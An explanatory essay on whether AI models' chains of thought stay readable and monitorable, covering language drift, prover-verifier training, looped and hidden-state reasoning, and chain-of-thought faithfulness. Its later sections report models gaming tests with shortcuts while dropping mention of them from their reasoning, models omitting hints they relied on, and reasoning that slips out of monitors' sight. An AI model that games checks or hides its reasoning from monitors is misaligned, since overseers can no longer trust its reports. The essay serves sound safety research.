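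The choice of vision network also affected how often a feature was most active on the object it was named after. With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, the patch that activated an object's feature most strongly was inside the box drawn around that object 93% of the time. With CLIP, a network that learns to match whole images to captions, this happened 20% of the time. In one picture, the feature for "cat" was most active in a patch that contained no cat.

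## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

A language model working on a long problem usually writes a chain of thought before it answers. Engineers can leave the network opaque and require only that this text stay in language people can follow. This constraint is compatible with irreducibility. Even if rule 30 has no shortcut, a model could work out row 1,000 by writing out every earlier row, and a reader could check each cell.

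### What has to pass through the text

Readable text could reveal much of the reasoning that matters, because a model can't fit a long calculation into one forward pass and has to continue it through what it writes. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much sequential work a model can do without writing anything down.

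The text doesn't have to contain everything the model has worked out. A model could calculate a great deal about a contract and write only "so clause 4 fails". It can also use attention to look up numbers that it calculated at earlier positions, which no reader sees. A result has to go through a written token only if the next pass needs it from the first layers onwards, and a token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

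Models may be able to do short tasks without writing out any reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, cites experiments on the longest tasks models can do without a chain of thought, where length is the time a task takes a person. Having 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double that length, although the post calls the figure uncertain. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts on circuit complexity about limiting a model's depth. They told him that this achieves little unless the limit is very low.

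### What rewarding right answers does to the text

Language models first learn to write by imitating people, so their early chains of thought are mostly readable. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes whatever it wrote more likely if the final answer was right, regardless of whether the text is readable.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model called R1-Zero this way. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the main R1 model, released in January 2025, the researchers added a second reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If a right answer earns 1 and the intended language is English, the total is 1.7 when 70% of the reasoning is in English and 2 when all of it is. The researchers reported that the added reward slightly reduced the model's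 performance.

That is a small loss, but requiring the model to keep to one language was also a weak constraint, since text in a single language can still make no sense. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) points out that bilingual people switch languages too, so it's unclear whether mixing languages was a real departure from human language.

Sullivan and Koller also prove a theorem that seems to make such losses unavoidable. They define a model's language drift as

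$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where P gives the probabilities of what people would write in response to a prompt x, and π gives the model's. The quantity D_KL is zero if the two are identical, and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to things people would write. The theorem holds that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that nobody can keep chains of thought easy to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks.

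The theorem is much weaker than this conclusion, because drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people and a model write exactly the same reasoning about a yes-or-no question, and people then answer correctly 90% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.9% it is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

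Sullivan and Koller reply that changing the answers while keeping the reasoning is still drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, a model that reached the right answer after typical human reasoning would have to be using the words in a new sense. A model could instead write a clear argument that only one expert in a thousand would find, which would also count as drift, though anyone could read it. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much drift practical training requires.

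Their experiments are more informative. Reinforcement learning changed a model's language more than imitation did when the model had to learn behaviour it was not already capable of. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data also produced models with different habits of language. If this happens in large models, one model might be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same tasks.

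### Whether illegible text does useful work

Some trained models write passages that people can't understand. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 53%. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the illegible passages are meaningful to the model.

But cutting passages out of a chain of thought leaves the model with text full of gaps, unlike anything it normally produces, and that alone could lower accuracy. Jose also had models answer the same questions repeatedly and found no correlation between legibility and accuracy. If models reasoned better in illegible text, the illegible attempts should have been right more often.

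Some of the unreadable text in a model's reasoning is probably accidental. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of seemingly random tokens in one model's reasoning. The bursts were unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. The report suggests that the model had drawn one of the many tokens to which it gave a very low probability. If that happens once in 10,000 tokens, a chain of 20,000 tokens will contain two of these accidents on average.

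Reinforcement learning can then reinforce random tokens that first appeared by accident, because when the final answer is right, training makes the whole chain of thought more likely. The report found this likely to happen. Removing the random tokens should then reduce accuracy little, if at all, because they were never part of the solution.

### Training for solutions that others can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of a stronger requirement in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a GPT-4-family model only to get school maths problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each question, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were reliable on solutions from before the training,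 but slower and less accurate on later ones.

The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the large model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In the prover's "helpful" role these solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be incorrect. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, so the verifier became harder to fool.

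The reward favoured solutions that the verifier found more convincing than average. In the helpful role, for example, a correct solution that scores 2 above the average earns 2, and an incorrect one that scores 1 above it earns −1. But a correct solution that scores 1 below the average also earns −1, so a correct solution earns no positive reward if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. This may be one reason the method reduced accuracy. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

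By the end of training, contractors could judge the model's helpful solutions as well as those from before training, and the model had become considerably more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% with legibility training and 80% with training only for correctness, so the legible model's share of wrong answers was roughly double.

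The amount of compute used to train the verifier also mattered. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose output was hard to read. With equal compute, the prover became accurate but hard for people to follow.

Kim and Lee almost eliminated the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learned only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Solutions from their version of the original game were right 22.3% of the time.

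These models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test the translated solutions on people. They also suggest that the ordinary game did so badly partly because its prover had to write the checkable solution without first writing a chain of thought. The loss in accuracy might therefore come partly from using the same text to find the answer and to justify it.

The translation doesn't show how the solver found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legible solutions, which a reader can check, from explanations of how a model reasoned. For a maths problem, a checkable solution may be enough. But if a lender wants to know why its model refused an applicant, a convincing argument written afterwards by another model could hide the real reason.

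### Reasoning in hidden states

Engineers can also let a model reason without words. In December 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, which feeds the model's final list of numbers back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut got 34.1% of school maths problems right, compared with 42.9% for the same model reasoning in text, but it took about 8 steps instead of 25. On an artificial logic task that required planning, it scored 97.0%, while the text version scored 77.5%.

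Much of the work since then has used looped transformers, which run each token through the same layers several times before producing the next token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes three such models, whose layers are grouped into blocks. The recurrent-depth model in the table repeats four of its blocks and uses the other four only once per token.

| Model | Repeated blocks | Loops | Block steps per token |
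|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Recurrent-depth model (2025) | 4 | up to 64 | up to 260 |

All three can still write a chain of thought, but they could compute more between one written token and the next. For example, a calculation that takes 26,000 consecutive block steps needs at least 591 passes in Nanbeige and 100 in the recurrent-depth model, so the recurrent-depth model could write about a sixth as much during the calculation.

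Extra loops help with some tasks more than others. The recurrent-depth model's score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school maths and programming improved with more. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step maths but barely changed how much information a model could memorise.

Many comparisons of looped and ordinary models keep the number of parameters the same, which gives the looped model more computation. *SMELT* (2026) instead matched the computation per token, the number of parameters outside the vocabulary layers, and the memory for earlier tokens. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice and are narrower to compensate. In experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models used 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute than ordinary models to reach the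 same loss.

A company that refused this kind of looping would therefore need about 7% to 22% more compute. That is far less than the 8-fold increase for the larger ParityTransformer, or the 100- to 1,000-fold increase for models with few connections. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. These savings are hard to reconcile with *SMELT*. Raschka explains that running 22 blocks twice takes about as much compute as running 44 different blocks once, so looping mainly saves the memory needed to store weights.

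None of these results shows that hidden reasoning now beats written reasoning at equal compute. To test that directly, researchers would have to train two models with the same compute, let only one reason in text, and give both the same compute for each answer. *SMELT* compares two architectures that can both reason in text. Coconut's comparison was more direct, but it used a very small model and gave mixed results.

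The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, feeds each token's final list of numbers into the next pass along with the written token, so a long calculation no longer has to go through words. Raschka reports that a model with this design and 1 billion parameters wrote shorter chains of thought on a maths test without losing accuracy. But the shortening disappeared once the model had learned to follow instructions. The researchers didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have had the same effect.

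According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the number of loops has fallen as models have grown, from an average of 32 in the recurrent-depth model's training to two in Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters. It would probably have risen if very deep looping were clearly better. The post's author relied on an AI model's summary of the research and hadn't read most of the papers. The strongest systems still write out their reasoning, which suggests that hidden reasoning has no overwhelming advantage so far, although companies also have safety reasons for keeping the text.

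### Whether the text reflects the computation

A fluent, correct chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The questions were short, so the models may not have needed to write the hint down to use it.

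Training that penalises what the text contains can make this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Because it also applied to the reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

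According to Google's safety report, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

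In a comparable run without a penalty on the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This was a small run and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. But someone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest in its work. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

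The prover-verifier game also rewarded the model for how its text read, but it checked the final answer against a known solution. The accidental penalty had no such check on whether the model described its own behaviour truthfully. Asking for clear arguments may therefore be safer than asking for reasoning free of bad intentions, because a reader can check an argument without knowing how the model found it.

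### What laboratories will give up for readable reasoning

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used looping. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the longest sequence of calculations in Astra's forward pass was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't estimate how much the limit had reduced Astra's capabilities.

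A model's written reasoning can become less informative without any change in architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. Raschka notes that the decline mostly accompanied shorter, less informative chains of thought, and argues that better models may make fewer mistakes and so need less text to correct them. Even if this harmless explanation is right, readers would still have less reasoning to check.

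OpenAI calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research and reports spending significant compute on monitoring Astra wherever the model uses tools. But it released Astra despite the decline in readability, so it evidently doesn't treat every such decline as a reason to hold back a more capable system. Pachocki thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

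A promise about a model's current depth may also be easy to reverse. Greenblatt points out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI could easily increase later. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and such a standard could set a limit using Redwood's measure of sequential work between written tokens.
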